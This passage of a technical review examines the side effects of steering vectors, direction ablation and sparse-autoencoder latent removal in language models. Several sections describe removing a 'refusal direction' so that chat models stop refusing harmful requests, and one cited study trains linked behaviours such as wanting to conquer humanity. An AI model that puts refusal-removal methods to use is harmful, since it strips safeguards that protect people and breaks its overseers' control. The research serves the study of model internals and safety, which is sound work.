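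Crosstalk with later readouts would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not establish that the overlaps come from superposition. The model may have learned to turn one behaviour into another between the steered layer and the probe, and the map would reproduce that link. A probe can also detect a behaviour that often occurs with the one it was trained to detect. If thorough answers in the training text are usually long, a probe for thoroughness may partly detect length.

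*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives more direct evidence that steering vectors are poor substitutes for readouts. It compares directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The directions range from the difference between class means, Δμ, which is the usual steering vector, to a regularised version of the discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. The discriminant gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary widely, because differences along them are weak evidence of class.

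To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker chose steering strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between means than the best direction for detection was. The best direction for a researcher's probe is not necessarily the one that later layers use. Two steering vectors can overlap little even when one of them overlaps strongly with the best detector for the other's concept.

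This may be why the best version of cosine similarity for the Gemma models worked. It adjusts the comparison using the covariance of ordinary activations and, apart from scaling, equals the overlap between one behaviour's steering vector and a discriminant for the other. The adjustment raised the variation explained from 6% to 22% in the smaller Gemma model and from 1% to 23% in the larger, but did not help in Qwen2.5-7B. When Ong and colleagues removed a component common to most of the vectors, the adjusted version explained no more than about 3% in any model, so that shared component accounted for much of what it had explained.

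### From terse to elaborate

One pattern also dominates the side effects. About 64% of the variance in each matrix lies along an axis from terse to elaborate answers. Vectors that push towards the elaborate end raise the scores for initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and lower the scores for minimal answers and punchy writing. After adjusting for how sensitive each behaviour is, Ong and colleagues estimated that each matrix contains the equivalent of about five independent patterns, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled matrices.

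This pattern does not seem to come from the judge scoring related behaviours alike, because when it scored unsteered answers for the same behaviours, the main pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance. A simple model based on answer length explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, but a vector's position on the axis had a correlation of at least 0.93 with how much it lengthened or shortened the answers. Length seems to indicate a broader change in how fully the model answers, which also affects what the answer contains.

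Accidental overlaps between thousands of features should produce many unrelated patterns of side effects, so one dominant pattern is only weak evidence of such overlaps. It suggests instead that the model learned to adjust these behaviours together, or that the vectors share a component. A shared component would be a fault in the vectors. For example, prompts that call for initiative may also call for longer answers, so the difference between means would include elaboration. Subtracting an elaboration direction from every vector and steering again would help show which explanation is right.

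The researchers instead subtracted the pattern from the completed matrix. At least 80% of the significant side effects kept their sign, and for about half of them the remainder was larger than the part the pattern explained. Elaboration accounts for most of the total effect, but many individual side effects need another explanation. This is especially true of safety behaviours such as refusal in the two Gemma models, where they were only weakly related to the axis, though refusal was strongly related to it in Qwen2.5-7B.

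### Making the vectors perpendicular

A researcher can test the role of overlap directly by removing it. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) did this for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They used a vector for each trait to steer Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B towards and away from it, and GPT-4o-mini rated the models' answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. They then adjusted all five vectors together until every pair was perpendicular, with cosines below 10⁻⁸.

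In Llama-3-8B, steering with the original vectors changed both the target trait and the most affected other trait by an average of 3.1 points. With perpendicular vectors, the changes were 3.1 and 2.9 points. In Ministral-8B, excluding neuroticism, which hardly responded to steering, the changes were 2.8 and 3.0 points with the original vectors, and 2.9 and 2.5 with the perpendicular ones. Relative to the intended change, the largest side effect therefore fell by about 9% in Llama and 17% in Ministral. By this rough measure, overlap between the vectors explains only a small part of the interference.

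The measure is rough because the questionnaire has only eight to ten items per trait and the measure considers only the worst-affected trait. The judge may also add to the apparent interference, since a reader who finds an answer warm and cooperative may well rate it as less anxious too. Making the vectors perpendicular also had drawbacks. Fluency was lower than in the researchers' earlier experiments, and a simpler method that adjusted the vectors one at a time reversed two of them for Llama-3-8B, so that steering towards extraversion lowered it.

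These results do not rule out crosstalk, because Bhandari and colleagues made the vectors perpendicular to one another but not to the directions that later layers use to detect the traits.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit from taking overlap into account. The goal was to make Llama 2 7B less sycophantic but warmer. Without steering, the model chose the warm answer 61.5% of the time. Steering against sycophancy alone cut this to 26.5%, and adding the warmth vector raised it only to 30%. Their method, which gives each trait its own coordinate, raised it to 42% or 43% with no change in sycophancy.

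Removing overlap may not have caused the recovery. In Ogasawara and colleagues' formulas, changing one trait's coordinate still moves the activation along that trait's original vector, so the gain must come from pushing a different distance along each vector. Choosing those distances jointly can compensate for overlap, but a stronger push towards warmth might have had the same result. Most of the loss remained in any case.

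Removing overlaps one pair at a time can also leave shared structure in place. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes steering vectors that changed how models reported their own attitude to risk. Vectors derived from risk dispositions kept 72% of their effect on average when the researchers removed the directions of one other family at a time, but the effect largely disappeared when they removed all the other families together. A vector can overlap modestly with each of several others and still lie mostly within the space they span together.

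### Kinds of refusal that share directions

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) represented each behaviour by a plane instead of a single direction. Their main experiments covered refusals of five kinds of request: harmful, sexual, deceptive, in breach of copyright, and against platform policy. For each kind, they took the two directions along which the difference between prompts for refusing and prompts for complying varied most. They then removed both directions from the activations and measured how much the model's preference for the label "refuse" over "comply" changed.

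The intervention was hardly selective. In Llama-3-8B, removing the plane for one kind of refusal changed the preference for that kind by 4.06 nats (units of log-probability) and for the other kinds by an average of 3.71. Across the three smaller models, the average effect on the other kinds was 91% to 96% of the effect on the intended one. Removing random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller.

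All five kinds of refusal end in the same choice between refusing and complying, and the planes that Sharma and colleagues removed still contained directions for that choice. Removing them should affect every kind of refusal, even in a network with plenty of dimensions, so this result does not show that five separate behaviours interfere with one another.

They removed the shared decision directions before measuring overlap between the planes. Overlap is the average squared cosine between the planes' best-matched directions, so it is 0 for perpendicular planes and 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B, far above the 0.0005 for random planes. But the correlations between overlap and the size of the side effect were only 0.43, 0.16 and 0.21 respectively, so overlap accounted for 3% to 18% of the variation.

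The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual and harmful requests, but removing the planes for those requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones. Sharma and colleagues propose that overlap determines which behaviours can interact, and that alignment with the decision directions determines how strongly they interact. This fits a readout that favours some directions over others. The evidence for their proposal is mixed. The pattern was weak in the Mistral models, and one analysis of the larger models found stronger side effects from planes less aligned with the decision directions.

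In a smaller test, they separated the directions that two planes shared from the rest. Removing the shared directions changed both kinds of refusal, while removing the others often had a more specific effect. They conclude that making vectors perpendicular often fails because the behaviours use some of the same mechanisms. Giving the model more dimensions would not remove such side effects.

### Links formed in training

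All these experiments start from a finished model, so the researchers cannot know which of its links came from training. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created the links themselves. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character with two otherwise unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and also urges people to give up their human friends. After training, the model showed neither behaviour when tested.

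They then trained the model on question-and-answer pairs that showed only the first behaviour. For all three characters, the second behaviour also appeared, in 49% to 93% of answers. It never appeared in models not trained on the documents. Training on a similar behaviour instead, such as explaining science like a classroom teacher, produced the second behaviour in at most 10% of answers. The link was therefore specific to the behaviours that the documents had paired.

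Steering toward the first behaviour also produced the second. Hahm and colleagues built a steering vector for the first behaviour from contrasting answers and added it to the model that had read the documents, one layer at a time. The table gives the highest rates of the second behaviour across all layers and strengths. For the last column, they first removed the vector's component along the second behaviour's steering vector.

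| Steered behaviour | Linked behaviour | Original vector | Linked direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Prefers quantum research | Wants to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships | 70% | 60% |

Removing the second behaviour's direction made almost no difference. Each rate comes from only ten answers, so a single answer changes it by 10 percentage points. Taking the maximum over many settings also inflates the rates, and the second behaviour appeared only within limited ranges of layers and strengths. But inflation cannot explain the effect itself, because in the model that had not been given the documents, steering towards the first behaviour never produced the second at any layer or strength tested.

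This is the clearest evidence that training can cause side effects of steering without overlap between the two steering vectors. Reading the documents changed what the model had learned but not its number of dimensions. The mechanism is less clear, and Hahm and colleagues leave it to future work. The vector for the first behaviour may contain a direction for the character as a whole, from which later layers produce both behaviours. Training may also have given the first vector an overlap with the second behaviour's readout. Subtracting the second steering vector would not reliably remove either the character direction or this overlap.

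Such links can also be asymmetric. When the researchers trained the model on the second behaviour instead, the first appeared in at least 97% of answers for two of the characters but never for Ducky. They suggest that the training answers, which used an ordinary voice to discourage friendships, may have taught the model not to sound like a rubber duck. So opposite or one-way effects between behaviours can have causes other than crosstalk.

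Training can even link behaviours that no document mentions together. Hahm and colleagues added a second set of documents in which characters who discourage friendships also recommend whisky as a present for classmates. Training the model only to explain science like a rubber duck then led it to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. They tested such chains with further training, not steering, but the result makes a side effect on an apparently unrelated behaviour weaker evidence of crosstalk. The effect may come from accidental overlap, or from a chain of learned links whose middle step the researcher has not noticed.

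## Side effects of removing a direction or a feature

If side effects come from crosstalk, removing a direction should cause fewer of them than steering along it, because ablating an absent feature changes other readings only in proportion to the square of the overlap. This assumes that activations have almost no component along the direction when the feature is absent. Most of the evidence comes from chat models edited to stop refusing requests. Their scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed, as predicted, but side effects were larger on other tests.

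### Benchmarks after removing refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction whose ablation made the model refuse harmful requests far less often. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga.

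Most benchmark scores barely moved. Averaged over the 13 models, ablation lowered MMLU by 0.5 points and the maths test GSM8K by 0.8. The main exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, topics close to those chat models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited model offered possible motives for secrecy. Whether this counts as a side effect depends on how broadly one defines refusal.

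The losses are also small partly because the researchers rejected any candidate direction whose ablation noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidate directions were unusable because their side effects were too large. The benchmark results therefore show that each model has a direction that can be removed with fairly small side effects, but removing a typical estimate of the refusal direction may have much larger ones.

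*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) adds a control with random directions in six newer models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Ablating the refusal direction changed MMLU by at most 2.1 points, and ablating a random direction changed it by at most 0.6 points. With 1,000 questions per test, differences of this size could be due to chance.

A random direction is also a weaker control for ablation than for steering. In steering, the researcher can make the random vector as long as the steering vector. Ablation removes only the activation's existing component along a direction, and for a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, that component is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. A fairer control would ablate an unrelated direction along which the activations' components are as large as those along the refusal direction.

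### Ablating a direction and subtracting it

Arditi and colleagues also tried to reduce refusals by steering, which subtracts a fixed amount of the same direction. The two methods worked about equally well. In Llama-3 8B, for example, both cut the refusal rate from 95% to 1%. They then measured the models' loss on three kinds of text. The table gives the average increase in loss over the 13 models.

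| Text | Increase after ablation | Increase after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | less than 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Reference answers to ordinary instructions | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| The unedited model's own answers to such instructions | 0.02 | 0.31 |

Crosstalk would produce this pattern, since refusal is mostly absent from such text, but so would too strong an intervention. Arditi and colleagues point out that activations on harmless prompts are already low along the refusal direction, so subtracting a fixed amount pushes them well outside the normal range, while ablation moves them much less. Another difference is that the researchers ablated the direction at every layer but subtracted it at only one.

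Comparing steering and ablation at matched strength would help separate these explanations. At a single token and layer, ablation is identical to steering with α = −h·v, so the two methods differ only in how α varies between tokens and layers. A researcher could apply both at the same layers and choose a fixed α for steering so that α² equals the average of (h·v)². Any remaining difference in side effects would come from ablation's α depending on how much of the direction is present.

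None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison. Arditi and colleagues matched the two methods by their effect on refusals, which is useful in practice but doesn't control for how much each method changed the activations. Duan only added directions. O'Brien and colleagues lowered Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score by 10 to 33 points when they turned up a refusal latent, a far larger drop than ablation caused in any of these 13 models. However, they used a different model and direction and were trying to increase refusals.

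### Stock forecasts with no refusals to remove

Knowledge benchmarks can miss changes in judgement. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes in a task unrelated to refusal. ("Abliteration" is a popular name for removing a refusal direction from a model's weights.) He compared Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B with publicly available versions from which a third party had removed refusal.

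Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read analysts' reports and the transcript of a debate, then predicted whether a stock would rise or fall over the next week. It also stated its confidence and wrote a sentence criticising its own decision. The test covered 60 stocks on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five answers per case, for a total of 21,600 forecasts across the four models. The original models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Weekly stock movements are almost unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models that read the same material reflects their inclinations rather than their skill.

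| Change after removing refusal | Gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of upward bets | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| The same, in weeks when the market rose | +13.8 points | +5.9 points |
| The same, in weeks when the market fell | +9.0 points | +10.3 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

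Both edited models were more optimistic in both rising and falling markets. Resampling whole weeks gave 95% intervals of 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Stated confidence rose in Qwen and fell in Gemma. Gemma's average fell only slightly, but the share of its forecasts with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Fafuła had preregistered three predictions: more upward bets, fewer forecasts with very low confidence, and less doubt in the self-criticism. He counts only the first as confirmed. Almost no forecasts from any of the models had very low confidence. He finalized the list of uncertainty words only after the run, so he treats the drop in those words as exploratory, along with the other effects.

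He took unusual care to check that the edit caused the differences. He ran all four models in their published numerical format with the same software, compared their weight and configuration files, and verified that each pair received exactly the same tokens. He found that the edited Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which had garbled its instructions, so he discarded its results and reran all its forecasts with the correct template. In an earlier pilot, which compared models compressed with different tools, the edit had seemed to remove low-confidence answers, but in the clean comparison the edited Gemma gave more of them.

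These checks make a software fault an unlikely explanation, but they do not show which part of the edit mattered. Both edited models came from the same publisher, which has not fully disclosed its procedure. Fafuła did not test models with a different direction removed, so an equally large edit unrelated to refusal might also have changed the forecasts. The results cover one role in one language, and the optimism could reflect a generally more positive tone.

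Crosstalk with an absent refusal feature is too weak to explain shifts this large unless the overlaps are far above typical values. The squared term only weakens features that are present. It could produce opposite changes in confidence if it weakened a feature for confidence in one model and a feature for doubt in the other, but more likely, the edit removed something present in the stock reports. Fafuła suggests measuring how the refusal direction overlaps with a direction for optimism or caution in each model, and checking whether the sign of the overlap matches the change in behaviour.

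### Lower scores in reasoning models

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ablated refusal directions in four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They then tested the models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a mixed set of hard reasoning problems. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score.

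The edited models also more often failed to finish their chains of thought within the token limit. On requests that the original models always refused, the share of unfinished chains in GPT-OSS-20B rose from 2.4% to 4.1% with the direction used for the benchmarks. With another refusal direction, estimated from the end of the prompt instead of the chain of thought, the share rose to 40%. Some of these chains repeated themselves endlessly or turned into gibberish.

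Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. The length of the answers tested may also explain part of the difference. An MMLU answer can be a single letter, while a chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, which gives small disturbances many chances to cause an error. If ablation added a 0.01% chance per token of a mistake that ruins the answer, a ten-token answer would almost always avoid such a mistake, but a 5,000-token chain would avoid one only 61% of the time. The same edit could therefore look harmless on MMLU but damaging on a test that requires long reasoning.

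The choice of direction may matter too. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for directions that reduced refusals and left the output coherent, but unlike Arditi and colleagues, they did not set a separate limit on changes to predictions on harmless prompts. They averaged over whole chains of thought, and chains that end in refusal probably differ from those that end in compliance in length, tone and other ways. The difference between the averages could therefore include features that the model needs for reasoning. The experiments also had no random-direction control, and individual scores are noisy because each problem on the mathematics test is worth 3.3 points.

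### Several concepts in one direction

A refusal direction estimated from two sets of prompts also contains whatever else differs between them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. If so, removing one could make a model less cautious in tasks where refusal never arises, and a model that gives less weight to danger when forecasting might well place more upward bets. This side effect would come from choosing the wrong feature, so it would occur even if the network had a dimension for every feature.

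*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusal prompts and finds that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions that share a substantial common component. Ablating a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets reduced refusals broadly. Trying to remove only one kind of refusal will therefore probably affect the others, as Sharma and colleagues found when they removed planes.

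Choosing the direction more carefully reduces some side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction to control refusal while penalising changes to the model's answers on harmless requests. Across seven models, ablating the usual difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 5.6 points on average, compared with 3.1 points for the trained direction. The share of the loss avoided ranged from about 10% in Qwen 2.5 3B to about 60% in Qwen 2.5 14B.

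About half of the average loss on this test therefore depended on the choice of direction. The trained direction may contain less of other concepts, or it may overlap less with the readouts of features that matter on harmless text, and the penalty rewards both. The remaining loss may come from the connection between refusal and the test's sensitive questions, which no choice of direction can remove.

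### Removing a constant along with the feature

Ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, but zero may not be its normal value when the feature is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that a feature's strength should be measured from a reference activation h₀, such as the average activation when the model does not refuse. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the component of h₀ along v. Their correction puts that component back after ablation:

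h′ = h − (h·v)v + (h₀·v)v

Suppose the component along v averages 5 on harmless requests and 8 on requests the model refuses. Ordinary ablation sets both to zero, so it moves the harmless activations by 5 on average, which is more than the difference of 3 between the two groups. The corrected version sets both to 5 and leaves the average harmless activation unchanged.

A constant like this undermines the prediction that ablation is cleaner than steering. Removing a component of 5 changes another feature's reading by −5(rⱼ·v), as steering with α = −5 would. With an overlap of 0.1, the reading falls by 0.5 even though the text has nothing to do with refusal. The side effect is then proportional to the overlap itself, and its sign can differ between models.

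The best evidence that the constant matters comes from a recurrent language model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. Ordinary ablation made it produce strings of numbers and word fragments, while the corrected ablation left its text coherent. This evidence is an example of output, without a score for general ability, so it does not show how much the constant matters in models that remain fluent after ordinary ablation. Marshall and colleagues also compared their method with steering on other models, including Llama 3 8B, but they measured control over refusal, not side effects.

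Removing the constant could explain the changes in the stock forecasts, including the opposite shifts in confidence. An easy test would be to repeat the forecasts with the constant restored. If the optimism disappeared, removing the constant would have caused it. Crosstalk might still be involved, because removing the constant can affect other features only if their readouts overlap with v or if later layers pass the change on.

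Switching off a single latent raises the same problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) divides the estimated effect of switching off a latent into a part due to its average activation on a task and a part due to how its activation varies between prompts. The part due to the average was at least as large as the other part in about half of the cases in GPT-2 and in 62% to 83% of cases in three larger models. Setting a latent to its average instead of zero removes only the variation between prompts, so comparing the two edits would show how many side effects come from removing the average.

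### Perpendicular directions that still interact

If two directions u and v are perpendicular, ablating v at one layer doesn't change the activation's component along u at that layer. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether this independence holds in later layers. They trained a second refusal direction to be perpendicular to the usual one, ablated each in turn, and measured the activation's cosine with the other across layers on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction reduced the cosine with the other in the later layers.

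They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer l in the chosen set:

cos(hₗ, u) = cos(hₗ with v ablated, u)

cos(hₗ, v) = cos(hₗ with u ablated, v)

To find such directions, they penalized the average squared difference between the two sides of these equations. The test is approximate, because they measured it only at the last token of harmful requests and the differences never reach exactly zero. The definition also depends on cosines, not readings. If the activation has a cosine of 0.3 with v, ablating v shortens it by about 5%, which raises its cosine with every direction perpendicular to v by about 5% without changing the readings along those directions. Counting this as an interaction is reasonable, since most transformer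 layers rescale the activation before reading it.

In Gemma-2-2B, the new direction and the usual refusal direction hardly affected each other. The researchers searched for more directions, each independent of the earlier ones. Several reduced refusals far more than a random vector did, although the effect weakened with each new direction. Ablating several independent directions together reduced refusals more than ablating one, but ablating the usual difference-in-means directions from several layers at once brought no improvement. Refusal therefore seems to involve several partly separate mechanisms.

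Perpendicular directions do not overlap, so the interaction between them must pass through a component of the network that responds to one direction and writes along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues applied the test only to pairs of refusal directions, where a learned link is the most natural explanation. Testing a refusal direction against an unrelated one, such as a direction for optimism, would give better evidence about crosstalk. If the two were perpendicular and still failed the test, the result would show that later layers can spread a side effect between concepts whose directions do not overlap.

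### Switching off latents to erase a concept

A sparse autoencoder lets a researcher remove a concept in smaller pieces. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this to correct a biased classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They examined the latents behind its decisions and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Their method, SHIFT, almost eliminated the classifier's use of gender.

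Switching off latents chosen by human judgement worked as well as switching off the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender. Finding those 55 required balanced data, with both men and women in each profession, which the human judges did not need.

The task includes a limited check for side effects. If the gender latents had also carried much of the information about profession, switching them off would have made professions harder to predict on balanced data. But a classifier that stops relying on gender also becomes more accurate on that data, and this gain can hide a loss of information about profession. The test also doesn't measure effects on other concepts, such as age or nationality.

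*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns SHIFT into a score for comparing autoencoders, based on how much the classifier improves after the edit. On Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders reached an average of 85% of their final score in the first tenth of training. A fairly crude autoencoder can therefore score well, so the score is a poor guide to whether a latent matches exactly one feature.

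RAVEL, a test in the SAEBench suite, checks more directly whether an edit isolates one property. For example, a researcher copies the latents for a city's country from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The edited model should say that Paris is in Japan, but its answers about the city's language and continent should not change. If the edit also changes the language to Japanese, it has a side effect. However, the model might have inferred the language from the new country, so the test cannot distinguish a learned link between the two properties from overlap between their representations.

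*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* shows how widely dictionaries spread this kind of information. It used RAVEL to find the smallest set of latents needed to change which countries Gemma-2-2B associates with cities. In three autoencoders with about 65,000 latents each, the search selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 latents. Some are probably specific to one city or country, and others may contribute very little. Even so, switching off any one of them would remove only a small part of the model's information about countries. It might also remove other information, as it did for the latent that had absorbed part of the feature for words beginning with S.

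### Different effects from the same latent

The researchers then asked whether removing a latent changes the output in the same way each time. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, switches off one latent in many texts where it is active and records the change in the logits each time. The comparison is with the autoencoder's full reconstruction instead of the original activation, so that reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of removing the latent. The simplest measure of consistency is the average cosine between these changes over all pairs of texts:

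C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over i ≠ k

Here Δᵢ is the list of logit changes in text i. A value of 1 means removal always changes the output in the same direction. A low value can mean the changes are scattered, but they may also lie in a few shared directions or point both ways along one line. The method therefore includes further tests for these patterns.

Of the 10,632 country latents with enough usable texts, only 25 (about 0.2%) changed the output in one consistent direction. For about 19%, the changes fell mostly within a small number of dimensions. Most of the rest had scattered effects or no pattern that the method could identify.

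Latents for more general operations varied even more. The researchers selected 239 latents that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word, applying an invented rule or translating. The method could assign a pattern to only 80 of them, and 74 of those were scattered. This variation is not necessarily a side effect, because a latent that helps the model copy "apple" in one text and "car" in another should affect different words.

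The results make crosstalk harder to detect at the output. Switching off a latent always subtracts a positive multiple of the same decoder direction, so any crosstalk at that layer should push a given feature's reading in the same direction in every text. After the later layers, however, the changes in the output usually have no common direction. A side effect that differs between texts is therefore not evidence against crosstalk, but fixed overlaps alone cannot explain it. The method also gives small and large changes equal weight when comparing their directions, so weak, noisy effects could make a latent look less consistent than it is.

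Removing other latents as a control helps estimate how much general damage removal causes. For each task, the researchers switched off the selected latents together, using only examples that the unedited model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. Switching off the same number of other latents, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, lowered it by 1.3 to 7.9 points. On a word-matching task, removing nine selected latents lowered accuracy by 81.6 points, while removing nine matched latents lowered it by 6.4, so most of the loss depended on which latents the researchers removed. In the weakest case, the losses were 4.3 and 1.7 points, so about 40% of the loss could be the general effect of removing any active latents.

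These matched latents were active in similar texts and at similar strengths, unlike a random direction in the residual stream. The control would be equally useful for measuring side effects on unrelated tasks.

The effect of removing a latent can also depend on the dictionary. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this in image models by training autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points. The researchers switched off a latent in one dictionary and its closest match in the other, then compared the resulting changes δ₁ and δ₂ in the network's output:

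error = ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / ‖δ₁‖²

A pair counted as matching if the error was at most 0.25. This is lenient, since an effect in the right direction but only half as large would still pass. The network and its feature overlaps are the same in both cases, so a pair can fail only because the dictionaries differ. A side effect that appears with only one of two matched latents is therefore more likely a fault of the dictionary than a property of the network.

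Removal can also cause few side effects only because it has failed to remove the concept. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this failure as a reason to prefer steering when testing what a latent does. Other latents may carry the same information, and the model may recover it from other tokens, so switching off one latent can leave the behaviour intact. Steering avoids this problem because it adds a signal, but it pushes activations outside their normal range. A fair comparison should divide the side effects by the change in the intended behaviour, much as Duan divided by the size of the steering effect.
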